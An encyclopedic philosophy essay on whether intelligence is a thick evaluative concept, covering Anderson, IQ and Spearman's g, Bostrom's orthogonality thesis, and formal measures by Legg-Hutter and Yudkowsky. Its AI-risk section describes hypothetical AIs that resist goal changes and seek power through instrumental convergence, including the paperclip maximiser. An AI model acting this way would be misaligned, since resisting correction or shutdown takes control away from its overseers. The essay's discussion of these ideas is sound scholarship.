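# Intelligence as a Thick Evaluative Concept and the Orthogonality Thesis

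## Thick concepts and the orthogonality thesis

A thick concept both describes and evaluates. Courage is the usual example. When we call someone courageous, we report that they face risks and approve of them for it. The orthogonality thesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed in the theory of artificial intelligence (AI), holds that an agent's intelligence places almost no limit on what the agent ultimately wants. The two ideas come from separate literatures, one on the nature of ethical judgment and one on the risks of advanced AI, but both bear on how to understand intelligence. Several philosophers count intelligence as a thick concept, whereas Bostrom treats it as a neutral capacity that good and bad people could have to the same degree.

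### Thin and thick

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts* introduces the distinction between thin and thick concepts with two remarks. When Jane says that Max is good, she evaluates him but tells her listener almost nothing else about him. When Max says that Jane is courageous, he praises her and also describes her as willing to face risk. Good, bad, right, wrong and ought are thin concepts, while courageous is a thick one. Concepts such as red and water are neither, because they describe without evaluating.

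The descriptive part limits what a thick concept can apply to. Calling an act selfish normally marks it as bad, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* points out that a bad act counts as selfish only if the agent gave their own interests a certain priority over other people's. Someone who breaks a promise out of forgetfulness may act badly without acting selfishly.

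Many thick concepts have little to do with morality. People use "shrewd" and "imprudent" to evaluate how someone manages practical affairs, "open-minded" and "gullible" to evaluate how someone forms beliefs, and "banal" and "gracious" to make aesthetic judgments. If intelligence is a thick concept, it is closest to shrewdness and open-mindedness, and calling someone intelligent need not be moral praise.

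The Oxford philosopher R. M. Hare drew a similar distinction in 1952, between primarily and secondarily evaluative words. The term "thick concept" comes from Bernard Williams, who adapted it from the "thick description" of Gilbert Ryle and Clifford Geertz. Ryle and Geertz called a description thick if it included detail about intentions or culture, whether or not it was evaluative. In *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), Williams gave treachery, promise, brutality and courage as examples and wrote that such notions "seem to express a union of fact and value". He held that they are world-guided, because whether an act was brutal depends on what happened, people can get it wrong, and those who have mastered the concept can agree about a new case. They are also action-guiding, because an act's brutality often gives someone a reason not to do it, though other reasons may outweigh that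 one. Williams denied that the most general ethical concepts, such as right, are world-guided.

Moral realists, who believe in objective facts about value, will object to this characterisation that the correct use of "good" also depends on how the world is. In *Thickness and Theory*, Scanlon (2003) took up Samuel Scheffler's point that ethical theories also use the concepts of well-being, consent and rights to privacy, which seem to have considerable empirical content. Thick concepts therefore differ from the concepts of ethical theory in this respect at most by degree. Scanlon thought the more fundamental difference was how much of an evaluative outlook a concept carries. Duty and wrong carry very little of one compared with honor and betrayal, which bring with them the outlook of a particular social world.

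Philosophers have not agreed on a neutral definition of thick concepts, so this section defines them modestly, as concepts whose use involves both evaluation and substantial non-evaluative description. The word "use" leaves open whether the praise in "courageous" is part of the word's meaning or only something speakers normally convey with it. Philosophers also disagree about how the evaluation and the description fit together. Separability is the view that they are distinct components, which one could at least in principle disentangle. Inseparability is the view that they form a whole that nobody can divide in this way.

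### Bostrom's thesis

Bostrom (2012) began *The Superintelligent Will* by warning against attributing human motives to machines. The political philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem to have had vastly different personalities, but their brains were nearly identical, and their minds are close together in the space of all possible minds. Evolution would probably give even an intelligent alien some familiar concerns, such as food, injury and the protection of offspring, but an artificial mind need not care about any of these as an end in itself.

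Bostrom then described a graph with intelligence on one axis and motivation on the other, where each point represents a possible agent. The thesis is that "intelligence and final goals are orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely ..." In other words, an agent at any level of intelligence could in principle have more or less any final goal.

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He preferred the word to "rationality", which some philosophers use in a more demanding, normative sense. An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal as a means to something else. If a student learns Russian only to read Tolstoy, learning Russian is an instrumental goal, and reading Tolstoy may be the final one. Intelligence in Bostrom's sense helps an agent choose good instrumental goals, given its final goals, but does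 not help it choose the final goals themselves.

The best-known illustration of the thesis predates it. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) imagined a superintelligence, meaning a mind that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. A well-meaning team of programmers makes a bad mistake in designing its goal system, and the machine turns the Earth, and then more and more of space, into paperclip factories. It resists every attempt to change its goal. It need not make any error of reasoning, since turning the Earth into factories does lead to more paperclips. The 2012 paper adds an AI whose only goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, and another that calculates decimals of pi forever. Bostrom thought that such goals would be easier to build into a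 machine than human-like values.

The words "more or less" cover some exceptions. A very simple mind may be unable to hold a very complex goal, because complex goals take up memory. For an agent to have a goal, the goal may also have to be tied into the way it makes decisions, which takes processing power. The other exception is that a mind that can modify itself and urgently wants to be stupid might not remain intelligent for long. Bostrom regarded both as weak constraints. They exclude some combinations of intelligence and goals near the bottom of the intelligence scale and make a few others unstable, but they do not rule out the paperclip maximiser.

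The thesis is also limited to what is possible. Bostrom notes in a footnote that it does not make any given combination of intelligence and goal easy to build. People who knew how to create a superintelligence might still not know how to give it a goal they chose. The thesis is compatible with predictable goals. Designers who succeed in setting an agent's goal can predict that the agent will pursue it, and a digital copy of a human brain might inherit that person's motives. The thesis would still be true if every AI system ever built turned out to be kind, because it denies only that intelligence guarantees kindness.

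### The place of the thesis in arguments about AI risk

The orthogonality thesis matters to people who worry about advanced AI because it denies that great intelligence brings good goals with it. If intelligence did bring good goals, the most capable systems would be the safest, and developers would not need to work on the goals separately. Bostrom concluded that we cannot assume a superintelligence would have any of the values people associate with wisdom, including scientific curiosity, humility and benevolent concern for others.

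Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, places the orthogonality thesis within a longer argument for catastrophic risk. The argument starts from instrumental convergence, the idea that certain instrumental goals serve a very wide range of final goals. An agent can neither fetch coffee nor make paperclips once it is switched off, and resources help with nearly everything, so agents with most possible final goals have some reason to seek power. The next step is that developers cannot be very confident, before they deploy an agent, that they have trained this tendency out of it. The orthogonality thesis supports this step, because it implies that training a system to be excellent at means-ends reasoning does not guarantee that it will care about human welfare or be averse to power. Tarsney pairs the thesis with a separate claim that alignment, the task of making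 an AI system want what people want it to want, is hard, or at least that it is hard to know in advance that one has succeeded. The last premise is that an agent with superhuman abilities that valued power would put humanity in catastrophic danger.

A person can accept the orthogonality thesis and still reject the argument for AI catastrophe, because the thesis is only that a highly intelligent agent could have dangerous goals. The disputes here are about how likely such goals are. Tarsney is unsure whether alignment will prove to be a hard problem, and cites the philosophers Gallow and Thorstad, who doubt that anyone has shown power-seeking to be a default tendency. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) questions a different step. It accepts that goals may misgeneralise to some degree, meaning that a system applies the wrong lesson from its training to new situations. But it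 finds no existing example that comes close to the failure the argument needs, and many of the examples involve very simple systems. One standard example is an agent that collects keys and ignores the chests they open, a mistake that any current language model could explain.

### What "value-laden" may mean

The graph works only if someone could, in principle, place an agent on the intelligence axis without first looking at its goals. If the axis measured memory instead, the thesis would be hard to deny, apart from the exceptions for very simple minds. The thesis would be doubtful if the axis measured wisdom, since many people would refuse to call an agent wise if it wanted only paperclips. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists "wise" as a thick concept. If "intelligent" is also partly a term of praise, can intelligence be an axis independent of goals?

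Writers who answer no often say that intelligence is value-laden, and the phrase covers at least three different claims.

Calling intelligence a thick concept may mean that the word praises as well as describes. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li (2022), in *Making Intelligence*, call intelligence "a term of praise" that is also supposed to describe people's abilities. They compare it with "open-minded", which describes how a person tends to act and also commends the way that person handles evidence. Cave (2020), in *The Problem with Intelligence*, also treats it as a thick concept, and focuses on how people have used the praise to justify the rule of some groups over others. Pleasant associations alone do not make a word thick. Reuter, Baumgartner and Willemsen, in *Tracing thick and thin concepts through corpora*, use large collections of text to separate thick adjectives such as "courageous"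 from adjectives such as "sunny", which people merely associate with something good. The praise can also be narrow, since a judge may call a fraudster highly intelligent and pass a longer sentence because of it.

"Value-laden" may also mean that values decide what counts as intelligence. Experts disagree about which abilities the word covers and where those abilities begin and end, and Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li trace the disagreement to the role of ethical values and interests in drawing the boundary. They compare intelligence to health, which the World Health Organization defines as complete physical, mental and social well-being. Nobody can apply that definition without a view about which conditions are good for people. Practical purposes also influence what counts as intelligence. Alfred Binet and Théodore Simon, for example, designed the first IQ test in 1905 to help schools identify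 pupils with learning difficulties. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) extends the point to artificial general intelligence, or human-level AI, and finds that its competing definitions rest on incompatible values but are presented as technical. All these values belong to the people who write the definition or set the test, and an agent can score highly without sharing them, even if it is hostile to those people.

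The remaining claim is that intelligent agents have good goals. *General purpose intelligence*, a long defence of the orthogonality thesis, argues against the instinctive thought that a smart enough AI "would figure out the right morality". In *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True*, Bentham's Bulldog (2023) quotes a related worry from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, that anyone who accepts the practical version of the thesis can no longer see education and knowledge as means of moral improvement. Aaronson's remark concerns what learning tends to do, whereas Bostrom's thesis is about what is possible. The thesis could be true even if education improves most people, so long as a brilliant and well-educated agent could still have terrible aims. Only the stronger claim, that sufficient intelligence makes good goals inevitable, contradicts it.

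The usual reply to that stronger claim draws on David Hume, who thought that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without some desire. If Hume was right, a superintelligence could know exactly what it ought to do and not care. Bostrom welcomes this support but does not depend on it. Even if some moral beliefs can motivate by themselves, an agent might have other standing desires strong enough to override them, or might be extremely intelligent without ever acquiring those beliefs.

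Some authors use the phrase "value-laden" in another way. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) rejects the orthogonality thesis, arguing that evolved "intelligence is inherently value-laden" because what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. This ties intelligence to goals, as Aaronson's worry does, but it doesn't make those goals good, since a parasite's perception also serves the parasite's needs. The argument is also about evolved minds, and Bostrom had already accepted that these tend to have motives typical of evolved creatures. It would count against his thesis only if it also held for minds that did not evolve.

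The word "intelligent" expresses praise, and values shape how people define it, but neither fact directly shows what an intelligent agent wants. An argument that starts from the praise needs the further premise that people who call an agent intelligent are commending its aims as well as its skill in reaching them. An argument that starts from a definition has to show that the definition takes the agent's goals into account, as it would if it required an intelligent agent to be able to question its own goals.

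## The view that intelligence is a thick concept

Much of the case that intelligence is a thick concept goes back to Elizabeth Anderson's philosophy paper *Situated knowledge and the interplay of value judgments and evidence* (2002). Anderson defended the feminist view that science is not and should not be neutral among social and political values, and she used research on IQ as one of her examples. Later writers have added to the case by tracing the history of the concept and closely examining how psychologists build and check their tests.

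### Anderson's three conditions

Anderson calls a concept "thickly evaluative" if it meets three conditions. Empirical facts guide people in applying it. It "licenses normative inferences", meaning that applying it entitles people to draw conclusions about what someone ought to do. And "interests and values guide the extension of the concept", the set of things it covers. Those things belong together because of their relation to something people care about.

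Intelligence seems to meet all three conditions. Whether a pupil can solve an equation, and how quickly, is a matter of fact. People who learn that she is intelligent often conclude that she ought to have a place at a selective school, or that her opinion deserves more weight. As for the last condition, two psychologists could agree on every fact about how well people sing, cook, comfort a friend and do algebra, and still disagree about which of these show intelligence. Chemists can analyse a liquid to find out whether it is water, but analysing singers would not settle whether singing shows intelligence, because the psychologists are partly deciding which abilities matter.

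Philosophical accounts of the everyday word also suggest that intelligence is a thick concept. Hand (2007), in *The concept of intelligence*, notes that such accounts are rare, and that recent ones owe much to Gilbert Ryle's suggestion that to act intelligently is to act well or competently in a particular domain. Curry (2021), in *Street Smarts*, also draws on Ryle, and concludes that intelligent people are comparatively good at intellectual problems that "an interpreter deems worth solving". The interpreter is whoever makes the judgment, so a sailor and a lawyer may have different problems in mind. Curry's wording may not fit every case, because someone who calls a fraudster intelligent may think only that planning and foresight are worth having in general, not that the fraudster's problems are worth solving.

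### Intelligence and social rank

Cave traces the use of intelligence to justify hierarchy back to Aristotle, who argued in the *Politics* that some people are fit from birth to rule and others to obey, and that the difference between them is reason. Aristotle thought men had more of it than women, and people who worked with their minds more than people who worked with their bodies. He called anyone who lacked it "a slave by nature". Plato had also wanted philosophers to rule, a generation earlier, but his proposal was radical, while Aristotle was defending the existing order.

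The idea then lost influence for a long time. Christian Europe valued piety above mental ability, and its rulers claimed power by divine or inherited right. Cave dates the revival to the seventeenth century and after, when republicans wanted talent to replace birth as a qualification for office and colonial powers needed a justification for conquest. Scientists later looked for measurements to support the ranking. They first used skull size as a proxy for mental ability, but by the mid-nineteenth century this had failed because the facts did not support it. In *Hereditary Genius* (1869), Francis Galton argued that mental ability was hereditary and determined people's success in life. Galton also coined the word "eugenics", and eugenicists made intelligence tests their main tool for deciding who was fit to have children.

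American psychologists active in the eugenics movement used Binet's 1905 test to rank people, although he had not designed it for fine rankings. Lewis Terman of Stanford, who published a revised version in 1916, predicted that research would reveal "enormously significant racial differences in general intelligence". During the First World War, psychologists tested 1.75 million US Army recruits. Carl Brigham of Princeton used the data in 1923 to rank what he called race groups, with the "Nordic" group at the top. He later admitted the analysis was baseless, but by then it had contributed to much stricter immigration laws.

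A history of misuse does not determine what a word means. For example, scientists used skull size to defend the same hierarchies, yet "skull size" is a purely descriptive phrase. Cave partly concedes the point, writing that the ideological use of the concept of intelligence "does not impugn the entire psychometric enterprise" (psychometrics is the science of mental measurement). Cave takes no side on whether the science of general intelligence is sound.

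But the comparison also helps Cave's case. Craniometrists had to persuade people that a large skull went with a good mind, but people did not need convincing that a good mind was worth having. Rankings by intelligence could justify privilege because the public already admired what the testers said they were measuring. This supports the view that "intelligent" is normally praise, but it does not show that the praise is part of the word's meaning. The long preference for piety also suggests that people have not always admired mental ability so much.

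Some critics judge the concept only by its effects. Gatley (2025), in *Education without intelligence*, argues that teachers should avoid the word "intelligence", much as they avoid "stupid", because intelligence testing harms individual pupils and undermines social justice. This argument would be just as strong if "intelligence" were purely descriptive, so it doesn't depend on the thick-concept view or support it.

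### Choosing the abilities

Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li build on Anderson's argument by examining the decisions that go into a human intelligence test, and they make a parallel argument about the benchmarks developers use to compare AI systems. They are concerned with intelligence as something people have more or less of, not the sense in which we ask whether there is intelligent life on other planets.

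Testers directly observe only how people perform on narrow tasks. One test has up to fifteen, including vocabulary questions, visual puzzles, searching for symbols and repeating a string of digits. The purpose of a test influences which tasks its designers choose. For much of the twentieth century, British schools used intelligence tests to sort children into longer, more academic courses and shorter, less academic ones. Doctors use cognitive tests to help detect the onset of dementia, and the designers of those tests have good reason to concentrate on abilities that decline early in the disease, whether or not those abilities matter much at school. The choice of tasks also has ethical consequences, because a child whose best abilities are missing from a school test may lose a place to another child.

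### Spearman's g as a way out

Some psychologists think that statistics can draw the boundary for them. In 1904 Charles Spearman worked on a problem that had held up the early study of mental ability, which was how to get from scores on particular tasks to anything more general. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Spearman's g is the hidden factor that accounts for this shared variation. In the simplest version of the model, each person's score on a test has two parts:

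score = (loading × g) + specific part

Here g is the person's level on the general factor, the loading measures how strongly the test depends on g, and the specific part covers whatever is peculiar to the test, including luck. If the scores and g are standardized, and the specific parts are uncorrelated with g and with one another, then the correlation between two tests equals the product of their loadings. Tests with loadings of 0.8 and 0.6 should correlate at 0.48. Psychologists use the correlations they observe to estimate the loadings, and then use the loadings to estimate g. The factor may account for nearly half of the variation in IQ scores.

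The attraction of g is that researchers can study it without deciding which abilities are admirable. The psychologists Russell Warne and Cassidy Burningham accept that definitions of intelligence vary between and within cultures. They therefore propose studying g, whose boundaries they regard as a matter of "statistical observation". They report finding g in 31 non-Western nations.

Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li reply that g covers only part of what intelligence researchers study. A popular taxonomy by the psychologist John Carroll sorts differences between people into three levels. Some differences extend across all mental tasks, which is the level of g. Others are specific to a family of tasks, such as those that use working memory, or to a single task, such as repeating digits. Researchers still disagree about how many families there are and what to call them, and they cannot settle that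 by appealing to g. This is a fair point about the field as a whole, but it does not change the position of a researcher who is interested only in g.

Another difficulty is that psychologists extract g from a particular set of tests. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li cite a long-standing worry that g might differ in nature from one set to another, in which case the choice of tasks would matter after all. The correlations also may not point to a single ability. In *Does IQ measure cognitive capacity?*, the psychologist Eric Turkheimer observes that one can represent the same imperfectly correlated tests as g plus special abilities, or as several correlated abilities with no g. The data give no strong reason to prefer either. This statistical doubt would arise even if values played no part, but values may have influenced the early twentieth-century dispute in which L. L. Thurstone opposed Spearman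 with a theory of several separate abilities. Anderson, following the biologist Stephen Jay Gould, thought that the two camps disagreed partly about whether society has a single hierarchy of ability.

Suppose all these doubts prove unfounded, and every reasonable set of mental tests yields the same g. The correlations would then be a fact about people that does not depend on anyone's values. But psychologists would still have to decide whether to call the factor intelligence, and they could not settle that from the correlations alone. Most people would first want to know whether g has anything to do with the abilities they already meant by the word.

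### Validation by outcomes people value

Psychologists answer that question by validating their tests. A test has predictive validity if its scores correlate with other things one would expect to go with the property being tested. Arthur Jensen, a prominent IQ researcher, said that IQ tests are valid if they improve predictions of how well people perform "in a larger, more important sphere of activity". So defenders of IQ point out that it predicts health, longevity, achievement at school and success at work.

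Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li argue that values enter most openly here. Researchers chose to predict health, schooling and work because people value them. If IQ had predicted only skill at crossword puzzles, few would have accepted it as a measure of intelligence, however strong the correlation. Other kinds of validity, such as agreement with existing tests or with behaviour outside the laboratory, can conflict, and psychologists cannot rank them without a view of what the test is for.

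The same authors also argue that researchers should demand more evidence when a mistake would do serious social harm. Philosophers call this the argument from inductive risk. A score used to send a child to a special school needs better support than one used only as data in a research paper.

Validation can also be circular. If a school gives better teaching to pupils with high scores, those pupils will probably do better later, and the test will seem to have predicted their success when it partly caused it. Anderson warned that IQ could become a "self-fulfilling prophecy" in this way. She also thought values could improve the research. From what she called the standpoint of justice, researchers would ask what it would take for members of every social group to develop their potential fully. This question comes from her political values, but the answer depends on discoverable facts, such as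 how teachers' low expectations affect their pupils. Akbay, in *Psychometric Intelligence Research*, describes a different circularity, within the science itself. During the twentieth century, psychologists adjusted their definitions, measurements and explanations of intelligence to fit one another, and in Akbay's view the field made no progress as a result.

### Turning a thick concept into a technical term

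A psychologist may accept all this and propose to use "intelligence" only as a name for g. Alexandrova and Fabian (2022), in *Democratising Measurement*, examine this strategy for thick concepts generally, with well-being as their main example. Scientists have often succeeded by replacing everyday concepts with new ones. Newtonian mass need not be what people ordinarily meant by "mass", so long as the concept is fruitful. Similarly, an economist might define well-being as satisfaction with life and judge the definition by its simplicity, scope and fit with the data, without asking whether satisfaction is what makes a life good.

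The philosopher Ernest Nagel gave the classic defence of this approach. He said that a scientist who calls an animal anaemic may be appraising it, which means judging its condition to be bad by some ideal of health, or characterising it, which means reporting how far its condition matches an agreed definition. Nagel admitted that the two are mixed in practice, but thought that scientists could and should limit themselves to characterising. On this view, a psychologist who reports that someone has an IQ of 130 could be characterising that person without admiring them.

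Alexandrova and Fabian accept the strategy for highly theoretical work that is far from any application. They think it fails for work close to law and policy, because scientists have some responsibility to foresee how others will misuse their results, and because the public supports science partly to learn about things that matter to it. A government may end up choosing which services to pay for using a measure of life satisfaction that researchers have called well-being. Researchers who keep the thick concept can make the value judgment themselves and defend it openly, or make it with the people the research will affect. Alexandrova and Fabian prefer the second course when research is close to policy, and worked out a concept of thriving with Turn2us, a British anti-poverty charity.

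Intelligence testing is often closely tied to policy. One British provider of such tests says that 1,200 schools use its data, and Gatley, who taught in English schools, describes how schools turned test results into target grades, shared them with pupils and used them to judge teachers. American universities have used tests of general ability in admissions. The technical meaning also enters ordinary speech. Curry (2025), in *On IQ and Other Sciencey Descriptions of Minds*, studies how everyday talk about minds adopts scientific concepts. Even if a psychologist defines "intelligence" as g, a parent may still hear a high score as praise.

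All this is a reason against a policy of using the technical term, but it does not make the psychologist's own statement evaluative, just as a patient's dismay at a blood test does not make the test evaluative. Well-being is also a harder case for Nagel than intelligence is. It is hard to say what well-being is without saying what is good for a person, whereas a definition of intelligence as skill at certain tasks leaves open whether the skill is good for the person who has it.

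### Values in the question and values in the answer

The same distinction underlies a more general objection to the thick-concept view. Doctors study cancer because it kills people, but the finding that a tumour has grown by a centimetre is not a value judgment. If values likewise guide only the choice to study intelligence, findings about it need not be value judgments either.

Risjord, Khalifa and Millson (2025) develop this point in *Thick Concepts and Impartiality*. They accept both Anderson's definition and inseparability, but deny that the values in a thick concept must therefore influence the evidence for claims that use it. Their example is "hypersegregation", a term the sociologists Douglas Massey and Nancy Denton introduced in 1989. Massey and Denton thought that different forms of residential segregation did more harm in combination, and this concern guided their definition. A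 group is hypersegregated in a city if it scores at least 0.6 on four of five dimensions of segregation, such as how unevenly its members are spread and how rarely they share a neighbourhood with the majority.

Once the definition was in place, other researchers applied it to the 2000 US census and found that Black residents were hypersegregated from white residents in 29 metropolitan areas and Hispanic residents in two, while Asians and Native Americans were not hypersegregated in any. Someone who saw nothing wrong with segregation would have got the same numbers from the same data, and the study would have been worse if a researcher's values had changed them.

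The same argument applies to intelligence tests. Values may explain why a test includes vocabulary and leaves out singing, but they should not affect who scored higher. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li agree that once researchers have settled the background questions, such as which tasks to include and what standard of validity to use, the quality of the research should depend only on truth and evidence. So at least their version of the thick-concept view does not make test results a matter of opinion.

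The objection leaves open whether "intelligent" itself evaluates. Risjord and colleagues think that "hypersegregated" remains a thick term even after sociologists have defined it in numbers, because people still draw conclusions from it about what is wrong with a city. But a concept can have boundaries that depend on human interests without evaluating anything. "Fuel" covers wood, petrol and uranium, which have little in common except that people get energy from them, and calling something fuel does not praise it. Anderson's condition about interests and values is therefore not enough to make intelligence thick in the sense of a concept that praises. Intelligence must also meet the condition about normative inferences, which is harder to establish. People do conclude that intelligent applicants deserve places, but they may be relying on a separate belief that universities should admit those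 who learn fastest.

### Doubts about the value of general intelligence

In *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, Klotz (2026) uses the word "intelligent" while doubting that intelligence is a good thing, which might seem surprising if the word is a term of praise. Klotz regards calling something intelligent as a "thick evaluation" of how it behaves in a particular situation, and denies that the word names a fixed capacity inside it. Klotz then asks whether general intelligence, the flexible kind that humans have, helps a species to last.

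The evidence that intelligence helps survival is mixed at best. Horseshoe crabs have existed for more than 450 million years, roughly 1,500 times as long as *Homo sapiens*. Birds with relatively large brains have lower mortality, but large-brained mammals face a greater risk of extinction because they have longer pregnancies, wean their young later and have smaller litters. When an asteroid wiped out most dinosaurs 66 million years ago, small bodies and a varied diet helped animals survive, and palaeontologists do not list intelligence among the factors. Humans have also invented ways to destroy themselves, including nuclear weapons, and Klotz argues that even an AI with good aims could create dangers of this kind.

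These comparisons do not show that intelligence is bad for a species. Horseshoe crabs are a group of species being compared with a single one. Klotz admits that we notice the simple lineages that lasted and overlook those that died out, and that no species able to deflect an asteroid has ever had to face one. The evidence also does not quite fit the definition, because brain size is a fact about an animal, not a judgment of how it handles a situation. Klotz treats brain size as an imperfect proxy and concludes only that the long-term survival value of general intelligence is an open question.

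Klotz asks whether general intelligence is good for those who have it. Even if it is not, "intelligent" could still be praise. Klotz separates survival value from usefulness as a means and from moral or intrinsic worth, and a trait may have one without the others. Someone can think that courage has prolonged many wars and still admire brave soldiers. Likewise, people who call someone intelligent may be praising how well that person handled a problem, even if they regret that anyone could solve it. But Klotz's question does not misuse the word, so calling someone intelligent cannot mean that their intelligence is good overall.

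## The view that intelligence in AI is a neutral measure of skill at reaching goals

Someone can accept that "intelligent" is usually a term of praise and still use it, in writing about AI, for a skill they neither praise nor condemn. Bostrom and several computer scientists do this. They define intelligence by how well an agent reaches goals, and leave open whether anyone ought to pursue those goals. Some of their definitions are formulas, so readers can see exactly where the goals come in.

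### Intelligence instead of rationality

Bostrom framed the orthogonality thesis in terms of intelligence because some philosophers use "rationality" for a "normatively thicker" concept. He meant that their concept includes more norms, since a rational person must have acceptable basic preferences as well as choose effective means. The distinction between thick and thin concepts is slightly different, because a thin concept such as *wrong* is entirely evaluative. In *General purpose intelligence*, Stuart Armstrong, a colleague of Bostrom's at Oxford, calls intelligence "normatively thinner" than reason. He means that it carries fewer norms, which makes it more like a descriptive concept such as *red* than like *wrong*.

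Bostrom's example comes from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Parfit imagined a man who cares about his own future pleasures and pains, except those that fall on a future Tuesday. He would rather face agony next Tuesday than the mildest pain on Wednesday, though when Tuesday arrives he minds pain as much as anyone. He knows that the agony will hurt and that he will be the one to feel it. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no position on whether it is, and says only that the man need not be unintelligent. He could be excellent at prediction and planning, and would use these skills to schedule painful events, such as dental work, for Tuesdays. An agent that lacked whatever faculty is needed to grasp moral facts could be equally skilled.

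The philosophy blog post *Bostrom on Superintelligence and Orthogonality* (2012) calls this reply "a dubious definitional game". It argues that if Parfit's example works, it works because people who were very good at prediction and planning could not sustain such an attitude. The attitude does cause practical trouble, because on Monday the man would pay to move a pain from Wednesday to Tuesday, and on Tuesday he would pay to move it back, leaving him with the same pain and less money. But a good planner would foresee this and could prevent it by making the Tuesday appointment impossible to cancel, which is what he wants on Monday. His foresight makes him better at acting on his indifference and does not obviously give him a reason to abandon it. The post concedes that the question is difficult to assess in the abstract.

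The complaint about definitions raises the more general question of whether Bostrom may simply choose what "intelligence" means, as a psychologist might use it only as a name for g. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, treats such a choice as what the philosopher Rudolf Carnap called explication, which replaces an everyday concept with a technical one. Carnap thought such a replacement could be more or less satisfactory, but not right or wrong. It should be exact, simple, fruitful for science and reasonably close to the old concept. Chen notes that defining intelligence as the time someone takes to run 100 metres would be exact, but nobody would recognise it as intelligence.

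Bostrom chose this neutral sense of "intelligence" because he wanted to work out what different kinds of systems would do, and thought that skill in choosing means was the most relevant concept. If a machine wants paperclips and plans well, we can predict that it will look for metal and resist interference. Learning that its goal is irrational would add little to that prediction, unless the irrationality would somehow lead the machine to change the goal. Armstrong would have preferred the word "efficiency", because "intelligence" has too many connotations, but kept the established term. Using "efficiency" instead would not weaken the argument for AI risk, since a very efficient machine with a bad goal is as dangerous as a very intelligent one.

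### Universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter (2007) formalized the idea mathematically in *Universal Intelligence*. They distilled dozens of definitions by psychologists and AI researchers into the view that intelligence is an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They included goals because if an agent pursued nothing, its intelligence would be unobservable and make no practical difference.

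Legg and Hutter did not want to build one particular goal into their definition of intelligence, or to assume that every agent understands instructions, so they borrowed a method from animal training. At each step the environment sends the agent an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent tries to collect as much reward as it can. A tester can set almost any task by changing what earns the reward. In one example, a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and wins a dollar for each correct guess. If the coins are fair, the best policy is always to guess one. If they are biased, an intelligent player will notice after a while and change the guess.

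The definition combines an agent's results in all such environments into a single score:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(μ,π), summed over every environment μ in the set E

The symbols have these meanings:

- π is the agent, a rule that gives the probability of each action it might take next, given everything that has happened so far.
- μ is an environment, such as the coin game. It is a rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward that might come next.
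- E is the set of all environments whose probabilities a computer could calculate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(μ,π) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of that environment in the total. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
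- Υ(π) is the agent's universal intelligence.

Suppose there were only two environments, with complexities of 3 and 5 bits. Their weights would be 1/8 and 1/32. An agent with an expected reward of 0.8 in the simpler environment and 0.4 in the more complex one would score 0.8/8 + 0.4/32 = 0.1125. An agent with those rewards swapped would score 0.075. The real sum has infinitely many terms.

Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight because they think intelligent agents prefer simple explanations. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. A more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58 as the fifth, but 58 would be wrong on an intelligence test.

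Deep Blue, the IBM computer that was brilliant at chess and could do nothing else, would score very low. A crude program that remembers which actions have brought rewards would score higher, because doing so helps a little in almost every environment. Luck in a single case hardly affects the score. Legg and Hutter imagine a stranger who lays out twenty banknotes, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or no?" The player keeps the note after answering yes and loses it after answering no. By the thirteenth note any sensible player is saying yes, but this time the stranger shoots anyone who says it. Yes was still the intelligent answer, even though a dim player who has not noticed the pattern may say no and survive.

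No program can calculate K for every environment, so nobody can compute an agent's exact score. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) describes an attempt to make the idea usable for real agents.

The formula places no moral restriction on what earns a reward. One environment may reward the agent for curing a disease, and another for making paperclips or hurting someone. Equally complex environments have equal weight. Legg and Hutter therefore describe the measure as objective, though they admit that the ranking of agents can depend partly on how one chooses to measure complexity.

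Universal intelligence differs slightly from the skill Bostrom had in mind, however, because the environment sets the goal. A brilliant agent that pursued its own aims and ignored the reward would score badly. Legg and Hutter concede that a more accurate framework would have three parts: an agent, an environment and a separate goal system that rewards the agent according to the state of the world. They combined the environment and the goal system for convenience. The three-part version is closer to Bostrom's graph, because one could replace the goal system without changing the agent.

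### Optimization power

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, starts from the agent's own preferences. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, wanted to measure how small a target an agent can hit. The calculation requires a ranking of the possible outcomes from the agent's point of view, and an estimate of how likely each would be without the agent's efforts. If all the outcomes are equally likely by default, the formula is:

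optimization power = log2(number of possible outcomes ÷ number ranked at least as high as the one reached)

Suppose there are 1,024 equally likely outcomes, and the agent likes four of them equally and more than all the rest. If it brings about one of the four, it has exerted log2(1024/4) = log2(256) = 8 bits of optimization power. An outcome picked at random would be this good only once in 256 tries on average. Twenty bits correspond to odds of about one in a million. If the outcomes are not equally likely, the calculation uses their probabilities instead of the number of outcomes. *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a later review of such proposals, interprets these probabilities as what we expect to happen if the agent does nothing or takes some standard action.

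The answer would be 8 bits whatever the ranking favoured. If one agent's four best outcomes are those in which a patient recovers, and another's are those in which the patient dies, each agent exerts 8 bits by bringing about one of its four.

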